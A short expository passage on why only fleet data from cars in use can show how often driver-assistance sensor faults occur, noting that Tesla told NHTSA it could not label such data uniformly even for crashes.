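Only data from cars in use can show how often the faults occur. A fleet could record every withheld reading, every disagreement between camera and map, and the condition of the lens at the time. The manufacturer would have to label this data well enough to find the relevant cases afterwards. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not do this uniformly even for crashes.
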